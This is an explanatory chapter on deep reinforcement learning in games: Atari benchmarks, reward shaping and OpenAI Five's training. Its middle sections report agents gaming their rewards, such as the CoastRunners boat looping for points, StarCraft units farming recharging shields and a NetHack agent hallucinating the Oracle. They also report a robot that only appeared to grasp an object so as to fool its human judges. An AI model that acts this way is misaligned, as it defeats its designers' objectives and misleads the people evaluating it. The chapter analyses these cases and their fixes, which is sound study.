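The bonus can also work against the designers' objective. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a test world, a room of 15 by 15 squares with one coin. Taking the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. With a large enough bonus, the best policy is to avoid the coin and visit every other square. Something similar happened in the Atari game Surround, where Never Give Up did no better than random play. Trapping the opponent scored a point but sent the player back to the starting position, while wandering kept producing new situations.

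Agent57 built on Never Give Up. It used separate networks to estimate returns from the game and returns from the bonus. With that change, its score in Surround was nearly optimal. It also learned 32 policies with different values of β and γ, and a controller chose one before each episode based on recent scores. In some games the controller mostly chose policies that explored at first and policies that pursued the game's own points later.

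The choice of γ was decisive in Skiing. The player skis downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds, but the only reward comes at the end. A penalty 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its value with γ at 0.99 and about 0.9 with γ at 0.9999. A related agent with γ fixed at 0.9999 beat the human score in Skiing, but its training became unstable across the full set of games. Agent57's controller could select the high value only in games where it helped.

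Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual test set, though that benchmark may understate what people can do with more practice. It passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. MuZero had a higher average than Agent57, at 5,662% of the human level compared with 4,766%. But a few enormous scores raised that average, and there were games MuZero could not play, such as the exploration game Venture, where it scored no better than random play.

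Go-Explore, first released in 2019, keeps a record of places it has reached, goes back to a promising one, and explores from there, so it doesn't have to rediscover the whole route each time. To decide which screens count as the same place, it shrinks them to coarse images. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, credit it with general performance similar to Agent57's, but they describe its shrinking step as highly specific to Atari. That step builds designers' knowledge into the observations, which DQN's use of raw pixels was meant to avoid.

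Kapturowski and colleagues then found that most of Agent57's experience was unnecessary. Their agent, MEME, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. On Skiing, it needed 721 times fewer frames than Agent57. Agent57 had used each recorded game to train only the policy that played it, while MEME used each one to train all 32 policies. MEME also reused its recordings more often, and limited how far its estimates could drift so that the extra training did not make them unstable.

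### Learning from two hours of play

Other researchers fixed the amount of play and tried to get the best score from it. The Atari 100k benchmark, introduced in 2019, allows 100,000 environment steps on each of 26 games. Each action is held for four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Kapturowski and colleagues consider this work important but point out that allowing so little play encourages researchers to concentrate on games where exploration is easy. The 26 games leave out the hardest exploration problems, so strong results on them would not show that an agent could learn Montezuma's Revenge in two hours.

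Researchers put the games on a common scale with the *human-normalised score*:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On the normalised scale, random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. Averages on this scale can mislead. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists scores for the agent DreamerV3, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual random and human scores. In Boxing, DreamerV3 scored 82, compared with 12.1 for the human and 0.1 for random play, so its normalised score is 81.9 / 12, or about 6.8. Its normalised scores in Breakout and Alien are only about 0.29 and 0.13. The mean of the three is 2.4, although the agent scored below the human in two of them. Many papers therefore report the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

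Some agents learn from so little play by building a model of the game. EfficientZero, from 2021, adapted MuZero and added training that makes the model's predicted next state match one computed from the real next screen. Its mean and median scores were both above the human reference. The Dreamer agents also learn a model, but they train their policies on imagined play that it generates. Both kinds of agent use extra computation to make up for having less experience.

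The agent BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster", 2023) uses a much larger network than DQN, resets some layers during training, and does not use a model for planning. It works best with eight weight updates per step, whereas DQN made one update every four steps.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, tested two ways of making BBF bigger. The first widened its single network from about 39 million weights to 210 million. The second, MeanQ-BBF, trained five networks of the original size and averaged their estimates, so that errors in one would partly cancel errors in another. To save computation, they used two updates per step in every version.

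| Agent | Weights | Interquartile mean | Training cost in GPU-hours, relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| Widened BBF | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.03 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.11 |

The widened network used the most compute and performed worst, probably because it overfitted to the small amount of data. MeanQ-BBF scored 0.96, close to the human reference, after two hours of play, though it beat plain BBF on only 15 of the 26 games. Its score is not a record, since BBF had already reached superhuman performance in 2023 with eight updates per step, but MeanQ-BBF used a smaller training budget.

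Other results from 2026 are uneven across games. The agent in *NASDAQ*, a form of Q-learning that also learns to predict what happens next, scored 17 in Breakout, where DreamerV3 scored 10, but only 35 in Bank Heist, where DreamerV3 scored 398. Even on a benchmark that leaves out the hardest games, a method that does well in one game can learn very little in another.

### A new game and an altered game

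Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, distinguish two goals that "general" can refer to: an algorithm that can learn many games, and a trained agent that can cope when its game changes. DQN and Agent57 made progress on the first. Both trained a new network for each game, so their results provide little evidence about the second.

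Blüml and colleagues tested the second goal with HackAtari, a tool that alters games by changing values in their memory while they run. The first version, described in *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations on 16 games, and by 2025 the tool had more than 224 on over 33 games. Most of the variations make a game easier, or at least no harder, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain an agent's failure on one of them.

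In Pong, trained agents had come to rely on the opponent's paddle to track the ball. The built-in opponent follows a script much like the three-line player described earlier, so its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height. In the altered version, the opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, and the agents play worse even though the ball behaves as before. Diagrams of which pixels influenced the agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents were following the ball itself.

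The researchers made other equally simple changes, such as stopping all the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, and moving the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one or three pixels. They tested several kinds of agent after 200 million frames of training on the original games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance on ten of a set of 15 altered games.

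They also recruited about 130 people. Each person practised one of the 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and altered versions for 15 minutes each. On average, people did better on the altered version in 13 of the games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the researchers had changed the maze.

The comparison favors people in some ways. The researchers chose these 15 games partly because most agents did badly on the altered versions, so the results do not show how often a random change would make an agent fail. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes, while the agents had to rely on what they had already learned. Agents can also still score well after a large drop. Over a wider set of 17 games, IMPALA's average on the altered versions remained above the expert human reference. These caveats do not explain why an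 agent that can cross a busy road has trouble when the cars are stationary.

Structured observations helped agents to some extent. Blüml and colleagues tested agents that received a list of objects, with their positions and sizes, instead of pixels. Changes of colour barely affected these agents. For one type, which chose its actions with decision trees, performance fell by less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. Most changes to how a game worked still reduced performance sharply. The object lists removed irrelevant visual detail, but an agent could still learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

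General vision-language models, which take in images and text, can attempt an unfamiliar game without further training. *AtariBench* (2026) compared several of them with agents trained separately for each of 16 Atari games, and the specialised agents ranked first on 14. Each test lasted only 30 seconds, so it measured quick reactions to moving objects more than long-term planning.

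## CoastRunners: a boat that scores without finishing

Like the Atari researchers, OpenAI used the game's score as the reward when it trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The agent learned to score points without finishing the race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players score by hitting targets along the route. The game does not directly reward progress around the course, though most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go together with finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

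The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets and drove in a wide circle, timing its movement to knock over each target just as it reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. Clark and Amodei reported that completing the course normally could not earn as much.

This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which an agent obtains a high reward in a way that defeats the designers' objective. The learning procedure worked as intended, since it found a policy with a very high return.

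### Why the loop wins

Some invented numbers show how this can happen even when finishing earns a large bonus. Suppose the boat hits a target worth 10 points every 10 steps, for ever. Alternatively, it can finish the race at step 60 for a single reward of 100. With γ at 0.99, the loop is worth

10 × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + …) = 10 × 0.9044 / (1 − 0.9044) ≈ 95

and finishing is worth 100 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55. Some changes to the numbers reverse the preference and others do not:

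| Change | Loop | Finish | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 55 | Loop |
| Finishing earns 200 | 95 | 109 | Finish |
| Each target earns 5 | 47 | 55 | Finish |
| The race stops after 80 steps | 52 | 55 | Finish |
| Three targets, which never reappear | 25 | 55 | Finish |
| γ is 0.9 | 5 | 0.2 | Loop |
| γ is 0.999 | 995 | 94 | Loop |

The bonus for finishing has to be above about 173 for finishing to be worth more than looping. Changing γ alone is not enough in this example, because a low γ reduces the value of the distant finish more than that of the nearby targets, while a high γ makes an endless loop worth even more. A time limit or targets that do not reappear after being hit would work without any change to the points, so designers need to know how the game behaves to judge a reward.

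### Potential-based shaping

The designers could instead reward only finishing, but then an untrained agent would get no feedback until it happened to complete the course. Designers usually address this by adding shaped rewards for progress, which can create loops of their own. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), cites a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

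The slides explain a solution that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The designers give every situation s a number, its *potential* Φ(s), and add this term to the reward at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential measures progress along the course, the boat gains reward for moving forward and loses it for moving back. Over a game of T steps, the discounted sum of the added terms is

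[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. If the term for the last situation is zero, the shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). This doesn't change the order of the policies, so the best and nearly optimal ones remain so.

The proof requires the shaping to use the same γ as the rest of the training and, in this basic form, the potential to depend only on the situation. If the game can go on forever, γ must be below 1 and the potential must stay within limits, so that the last term shrinks to zero. Situations that end the game must have a potential of zero. Otherwise a boat might do well by crashing just before the finish, where its potential is high. The course notes *Reward Shaping* mention a later extension to potentials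 that change over time.

To apply this to the boat, the designers would first remove the points for targets and give 100 for finishing. Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, and one lap of the lagoon takes the boat through potentials of 5 and 10 and back to 0. With γ at 0.99, the three added rewards are 4.95, 4.9 and −10. Discounted to the start of the lap, they come to

4.95 + 0.99 × 4.9 − 0.99² × 10 = 0

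Circling now earns nothing, however long it continues. Finishing is still worth about 55, because the potential drops to zero at the line, which cancels the shaping reward the boat collected on the way. The shaping helps because it gives the boat feedback from its first few moves.

Adding the potential-based shaping term F to the original score would not have stopped the boat from circling. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, and circling earned a higher score than finishing. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That description is fair if finishing is the underlying reward, but OpenAI's experiment used the score itself as the reward.

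Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) claim that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper, but *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, reports that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses without the guarantee. One reason is that designers may find it hard to express their advice as a number for every situation. The guarantee also doesn't cover learning speed, and a poor potential can slow learning down. The ideal potential would be the value of each situation under the best policy, which is what the agent is trying to learn. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for certain learning methods, shaping with a potential has the same effect as starting the value estimates at that potential.

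Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but it cannot change which style of play earns the most reward. Designers who want a car to avoid collisions, even if it drives more slowly, need a reward that changes the best policy. Bonuses for intermediate events are easy to write, and OpenAI used many of them in the strategy game Dota 2.

### Wrong rewards, faulty goal tests and simulator bugs

An agent can also defeat its designers' objective when the reward is sensible. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly written by the researchers involved. The cases from games have different causes and need different fixes.

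The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. Its designers chose the wrong reward. They rewarded the agents for reducing an enemy's health or shields, but the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, recharge. The agents learned to leave Protoss enemies alive, wait for their shields to recover and then attack again. Immediately killing an enemy with 100 health points and 50 shield points would earn 150, while every full recharge would make another 50 available. As with the targets in the lagoon, the agents could keep earning reward from the same shields.

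In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the reward was reasonable but the test for success was faulty. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, gave an agent a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. They added a second reward based on a language model's judgements about events in the game. The agent succeeded in about 30% of games, on a task where no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. (Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%.)

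When the researchers looked at how the agent played, they found that it stayed on the first level instead of going down to the Oracle. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. In NetHack this causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen change its appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the goal test counted this as a success because it checked only what was on the screen. Fixing this required a test that checked which character was really there, not a larger reward for finding the Oracle.

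Klissarov and colleagues call it "misalignment by composition" when a sensible learned reward, combined with a task reward, produces an agent that fails at the task. They speculated that the learned reward had helped their agent explore better, making it more likely to reach rare parts of the game. Earlier agents had trained in the same environment without finding the exploit, so not having seen an exploit in past experiments is weak evidence that a goal test is sound.

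A team at OpenAI ran into simulator bugs when it trained agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The physics software let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, so the seekers learned to climb on top of a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. The fix for these tricks belongs in the physics software, because the rewards for staying hidden and for finding the hiders already matched the purpose of the game.

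### Human judges, language models and sparse rewards

No general method can make an imperfect reward safe in every case. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards "unhackable" if changing the policy can never improve one while worsening the other. If an agent can use any policy that chooses actions with some randomness, two rewards that rank policies differently can have this property only if one of them is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. The result does not establish how likely an agent is to find a harmful policy, so the alternatives to a hand-written reward still need testing in practice.

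Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. In the usual method, a person watches two clips and picks the better one. A network learns to give each clip a score r, such that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If clip A has a score of 2 and clip B has a score of 1, the probability that a person chooses A is about 73%. If the person does choose A, training pushes the scores further apart. The agent then uses the learned scores as its reward. Someone who saw a clip of the boat circling in the lagoon next to a clip of a normal lap would presumably choose the lap.

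Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 robotics experiment that exposed a weakness in this method. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its claw between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers added visual cues to help the human judges gauge depth. They still had to decide what the judges could see, even though they did not have to write a formula for grasping.

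Klissarov and colleagues replaced the person with a language model. They had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 compare pairs of the short messages that NetHack displays after events such as killing a monster. An agent trained only on the resulting reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The researchers still wrote the language model's instructions and adjusted its reward by hand. They reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same game, partly to keep the agent from fixating on one thing. This did not prevent the hallucination trick, because the faulty goal test was part of the environment.

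Language models can also set the weights in a reward that people have written. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, used a racing game whose reward was a weighted sum, like Stockfish's old evaluation function. People wrote the terms, such as those for speed and leaving the road. OpenAI's o3 chose the weights, then revised them five times using statistics from the trained agent. The share of successful laps rose from 12.4% to 73.6% after the first revision and reached 80.4% after the last. A human expert using the same statistics reached a peak of 93.6% after four revisions, but the fifth lowered the share to 26%. This was one expert on one task, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. The language model could not have added a missing term, because it could only change the weights.

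Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, went further and had a language model write the whole reward function as code. They gave it the goal of winning races while obeying the usual rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model that can interpret video picked the best agent, and one of the researchers commented on its driving before the next round. The team compared the final agents with GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent, and disqualified any that spent too long in contact with other cars or off the course.

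| Method | Runs within the limits | Runs that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Language models can therefore write rewards for expert-level racing, but the agents usually broke the limits when no person checked them. The researchers limited time off the course because some agents took illegal shortcuts. The search also took a lot of compute. A full training run for GT Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The twenty shorter runs in one search add up to about four times that training, not counting the final agent's full run.

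Designers can also drop the intermediate rewards and reward only success, as researchers did in the strategy game Generals.io. Klissarov and colleagues tried this in NetHack with a reward for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward alone never succeeded, and adding a bonus for novelty did not help. The reward for reaching the Oracle was also sparse, but the agent still found a way to collect it without going there.

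After the researchers removed the shaped reward from the StarCraft battles, the units learned to run out of the area in which the agents controlled them. StarCraft's built-in script then took control of the units and fought competently. Because the reward rose during training, the researchers had thought that the agents were learning to fight. They had to change the environment so that the script could no longer take control.

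## Dota 2: self-play with shaped rewards and scripted parts

OpenAI Five learned the online strategy game Dota 2 by playing against itself, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. Its designers rewarded it for winning and for twenty other kinds of event, such as collecting gold, and left several parts of the game to hand-written scripts. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program was built and trained.

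### Twenty thousand decisions before a result

Two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one *hero*, a character with its own abilities. Three paths called lanes connect the bases, with defensive towers along them, and both bases send out a stream of weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. Players earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, which makes their own heroes stronger. The game ends when one team destroys the other's *ancient*, the main building in its base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so players have to guess what their opponents are doing elsewhere.

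A Dota 2 game takes about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, which adds up to about 20,000 decisions for each hero and 100,000 for the team. A chess game usually lasts about 80 moves, so a reward given only at the end of a game provides far less information about each decision in Dota 2 than in chess.

Discounting makes the final result even fainter. Berner and colleagues express γ as a *horizon*, roughly the stretch of game time over which future rewards count:

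H = T / (1 − γ)

T is the game time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. A horizon of three minutes corresponds to a γ of about 0.9993. A win 20 minutes away is 9,000 decisions away, so it counts for 0.9993⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.002, of its value. With a horizon of one hour it would count for about 0.7, but the return for each action would include many later events unrelated to that action. The team started with a horizon of one minute and lengthened it to 14 minutes as the agent improved.

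### What the network observed and how it trained

At each step, the agent received about 16,000 numbers instead of an image of the screen. These came from an interface to the game and included the position and health of every visible unit. Berner and colleagues wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and drawing the screen for every practice game would have multiplied the computation many times. OpenAI (2018) estimated that the drawing alone would take thousands of graphics processors.

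The interface hid whatever a human player could not see. It supplied other information all at once, whereas a person has to move the view and click on things to read their details. It also omitted some things that players can see. Early versions of the agent, for example, received no information about shrapnel, an attack that covers an area of ground. The agent learned to walk out of the area when its health began to fall, but not to avoid walking in.

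Five copies of one network with 159 million weights controlled the five heroes, and an extra input identified the hero each copy controlled. Most of the weights were in an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries a set of numbers from one step to the next, so the network could take account of an enemy that had gone out of sight. The network picked an action, such as attacking or casting a spell, and a target for it. The number of available combinations averaged between 8,000 and 80,000, depending on the hero.

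OpenAI's figures for reaction time differ because the system changed. The June 2018 version reacted in 80 milliseconds on average. The final version took 217 milliseconds because the game kept running while the network computed its next action. People take about 250 milliseconds in laboratory tests, and probably longer in the middle of a game.

OpenAI trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much one batch of games can change the policy. PPO compares an action's new probability with its probability when the agent took it. With OpenAI's setting of 0.2, further increases no longer improve the objective once a successful action is 1.2 times as likely as it was. If the agent had attacked with a probability of 10% and the attack went well, that experience would raise the probability to about 12% and no further. The agent then plays more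 games with the updated policy.

In 80% of the practice games, both teams used the latest network. In the other 20%, one team used an older version, because an agent that plays only against its latest version can forget how to beat other styles of play. The program chose older versions that still posed a challenge, and it became less likely to choose a version again each time the current agent beat it.

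OpenAI also varied the training games. Roshan, a monster that neither team controls, was far too strong for the agents early in training, so they learned to avoid it and kept avoiding it after they were strong enough to kill it. OpenAI therefore gave Roshan a random amount of health in each game, sometimes almost none, so that even weak agents could discover that killing it was worthwhile.

### Twenty-one rewards

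Team members who knew Dota 2 wrote the reward at the start of the project and made only minor changes to it afterwards. "Team" rewards go to all five heroes, while "solo" rewards go only to the hero involved.

| Event | Reward | Given to |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Damage to the enemy ancient, as a fraction of its health | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying the last enemy barracks, which unlocks stronger creeps | 4 | Team |
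| Destroying a tower of the first, second, third or fourth tier | 2.25, 3, 4.5 or 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine, a building that heals heroes | 2.25 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | Team |
| Losing the courier, a unit that delivers items | −2 | Team |
| Dying | −1 | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 | Solo |
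| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | Solo |
| Each unit of gold spent without using the courier | 0.0006 | Solo |
| Change in health, as a fraction of the maximum | 2 | Solo |
| Change in mana (energy for spells), as a fraction of the maximum | 0.75 | Solo |
| Landing the blow that kills an enemy creep | −0.16 | Solo |
| Killing a creep on one's own side, to deny it to the enemy | 0.15 | Solo |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | Solo |

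A kill brings gold and experience, which already earn a large reward, so the separate rewards for kills are negative. They reduce the total without making it negative. For health, the designers used a curve that makes the last points the most valuable. Falling from full health to half reduces a hero's reward by about 0.56, and falling from half to zero reduces it by about 1.44, before the penalty for dying.

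The designers added the lane penalty because the agents tended to move as a group of five in one lane, which gave up the gold in the other two. During training, they assigned heroes to random lanes and penalised them for leaving. Berner and colleagues later tested training without this rule and found that it had made little difference.

The program then subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that one side's gain is always the other side's loss. It also multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time. Heroes become more powerful late in the game and collect rewards much faster, so without this correction the agent would learn mostly about the late game. After 30 minutes, destroying a third-tier tower earns 4.5 × 0.6³, or about 0.97, while a win still earns 5.

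The third adjustment divides rewards among teammates. If ρᵢ is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the average for the team, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

The designers called τ (tau) "team spirit". At 0, heroes receive only their own rewards, and at 1 all five receive the same amount.

Suppose a hero kills an enemy and gains 300 gold and 400 experience. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the health both heroes lost in the fight. The killer's own reward is

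300 × 0.006 + 400 × 0.002 − 0.6 = 2.0

The victim's own reward is −1, and the other eight heroes receive no reward. The killer's team averages 0.4 and the victim's team averages −0.2. With team spirit at 0.3, the killer's reward is 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.52. Subtracting the enemy average of −0.2 raises this to 1.72.

| Hero | Own reward | Team spirit 0 | Team spirit 0.3 | Team spirit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
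| Killer | 2.0 | 2.20 | 1.72 | 0.60 |
| Each of the killer's teammates | 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Victim | −1.0 | −1.40 | −1.16 | −0.60 |
| Each of the victim's teammates | 0 | −0.40 | −0.46 | −0.60 |

In every column, the ten rewards add up to zero. If the kill happens 20 minutes into the game, the time adjustment multiplies each reward by 0.36, so with team spirit at 0.3 the killer gets about 0.62.

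OpenAI wanted heroes to act for the team, so it aimed for a team spirit of 1, which rewards them for doing so. Early in training, however, a hero learns faster from rewards for its own successes than from shared rewards that also depend on its four teammates. In tests, a value of 0 worked best at the very start of training, but values of 0.3 to 0.5 soon overtook it. OpenAI raised the setting from 0.3 to 1 over the project.

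Berner and colleagues say that they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but that its guarantee does not apply. For instance, a hero earns reward for gaining gold but does not lose that reward when the gold is lost. While debugging, they found that setting 128 of the network's weights to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against the unaltered version but left its shaped reward about the same, which may be why training had not found the improvement. For a time, a bug in the reward code also gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25, though that version of the agent still beat good amateur players.

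### Training on wins and losses alone

To find out how much the extra rewards mattered, Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they trained an agent with a reward based only on winning or losing. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a player about 8 points ahead wins 80% of games. The agent reached 155. OpenAI's hand-written script, which could defeat beginners but not amateurs, scored about 100 to 105. So the agent learned to beat the script consistently from wins and losses alone, which surprised the researchers.

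The agent rewarded only at the end of the game needed far more practice than one with the shaped reward. As one might expect, it also played worse early in games than near the end. The experiment also lengthened the horizon from three minutes to an hour, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. But with a three-minute horizon, the final result would have had almost no influence on how the agent learned to play early in the game.

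OpenAI had seen something similar in the simpler one-against-one version of Dota 2. With a reward only for winning or losing, training took about ten times as long, and the agent levelled off at semi-professional standard, below OpenAI's best agent for that version. A two-against-two agent learned to block its own creeps to slow their advance, a useful technique that OpenAI had previously written a special reward for. These experiments suggest that many of the shaped rewards sped up training, and that the agent could have learned at least some of the behaviour without them. Nobody trained a win-or-loss agent for long enough to show whether it could reach professional level.

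### What stayed scripted or left out

OpenAI Five learned how to move, fight and use most items, but scripts made four other kinds of decision throughout:

| Decision | Script |
|---|---|
| Which abilities to improve | A fixed order for each hero |
| Which items to buy | A fixed order for each hero, plus rules for restocking consumable items |
| Which items to keep ready for use | A rule that keeps roughly the most valuable ones |
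| Where to send the courier | Hand-written rules for each state the courier can be in |

The item and ability lists came from the old scripted player. During training, the program varied them at random so that the agent would face opponents with different equipment. Some of the substitute items came from statistics on what people usually buy, which were the only data from human games that the system used.

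Most of these scripts remained because the project began with a small set of learned actions and added others gradually. Berner and colleagues thought that a fully learned agent could eventually play better, but each new action took engineering work and could destabilise training. An agent might try a new action a few times, do badly and never use it again, so it would not discover the rare situations where the action helped. Once the agent reached superhuman level, the team saw no reason to remove the remaining scripts.

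The team did successfully replace one script with learned control. It governed buybacks, in which a player spends gold to revive a dead hero at once. When the network first took over this decision, it made worse choices than the script. The rest of its strategy then began to adapt to games in which everyone misused buybacks, and its overall skill fell. The team went back and introduced the learned version in a small share of practice games, then gradually raised that share to 100%, increasing it only while the agent's rating held up.

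The developers let the network learn item swapping but later restored the script. In a Reddit question-and-answer session hosted by team member nadipity, they said that the network had learned to manage its items reasonably well but no better than the script. Training had also become unstable in the weeks before the match against the world champions, and they suspected that the newest actions were the cause. They had promising results with learned item purchases too, but ran out of time.

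Learned and scripted parts could also work against each other. The script bought wards, which players place on the map to see distant areas. Viewers noticed that the agent sometimes put four in the same spot, and the developers suspected it was getting rid of them to make room for more valuable items.

The agent could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI banned four items and power-ups that let one player control several units. Before the 2019 match, the team spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. OpenAI (2019) reported that the agent's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of players but was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time. In another experiment in the paper, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. That experiment covered only early training and tested every agent on the same few heroes, so it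 showed that a larger pool did little to slow learning of the original heroes but did not test whether the agent could play the new ones at professional level.

Restrictions also affected the agent's style. Until August 2018, each hero had its own indestructible courier, instead of the whole team sharing one vulnerable courier. As OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains, the couriers constantly delivered healing items, so the agent learned to attack almost without pause, and many viewers felt they were watching a different game.

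### Surgery

During the project, Dota 2's publisher kept releasing new versions of the game, and OpenAI kept changing its own code to add observations, actions and items. Changing the number of inputs normally means training a new network from scratch. OpenAI instead developed a set of methods, which it called *surgery*, for changing a trained network without losing its skill.

Suppose one unit in the network adds up two inputs, 0.5 and 1.0, with weights of 2 and 3, for a total of 4. The designers want to add a third input, the number of seconds until a bonus item appears, which is currently 20. If they give the new input a weight of zero, the total is still

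0.5 × 2 + 1.0 × 3 + 20 × 0 = 4

The network therefore plays exactly as before. Training can then move the weight away from zero if the new information is useful.

To add units inside the network, the team gave the new units random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, so that they didn't affect the following layer at first. This did not work for the LSTM, because its outputs feed back into it. When the team doubled the LSTM's size in August 2018, they gave the new connections small random weights, as large as possible without reducing the agent's skill. Surgery couldn't remove inputs, so the network kept receiving some obsolete ones, fixed at a constant value.

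The team performed more than twenty of these operations in ten months. One new version of Dota 2 came into use eight days before the match against the champions, far too late to train a new agent.

### The cost, and a second run at a fifth of it

Berner and colleagues estimate that training up to the match against the champions used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI reported 800 in its announcement two days after the match, which is within that margin, and the total was 820 when the team stopped training on April 22. The 770 estimate is about 130,000 times OpenAI's estimate for AlexNet.

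All three totals cover only the updates to the network, which accounted for about 30% of the money spent on training. Choosing actions in practice games took another 30%, running the games took 30%, and the rest was overhead. At its largest, the system used 1,536 graphics processors for the updates, nearly as many more to choose actions, and 172,800 processor cores to run the games. The finished agent needed 32 virtual cores to play a game.

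OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2, at an average of 250 years a day. The project took ten months, rather than the 180 days these figures imply, because it included restarts and returns to earlier versions. The system needed so much play partly because its training method required fresh data. Early in training, using each recording two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning. Adding hardware also brought diminishing returns. Using eight times as much data per update made early training only about two and a half times as fast.

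After the match, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights. It used the final version of the game and the final network design from the start, though the team adjusted four training settings during the run, including the horizon and team spirit. Rerun took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the compute used for the original agent. (The paper gives its end date as both June 12 and July 12, 2019, but only July 12 fits a two-month run that began on May 18.) Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training.

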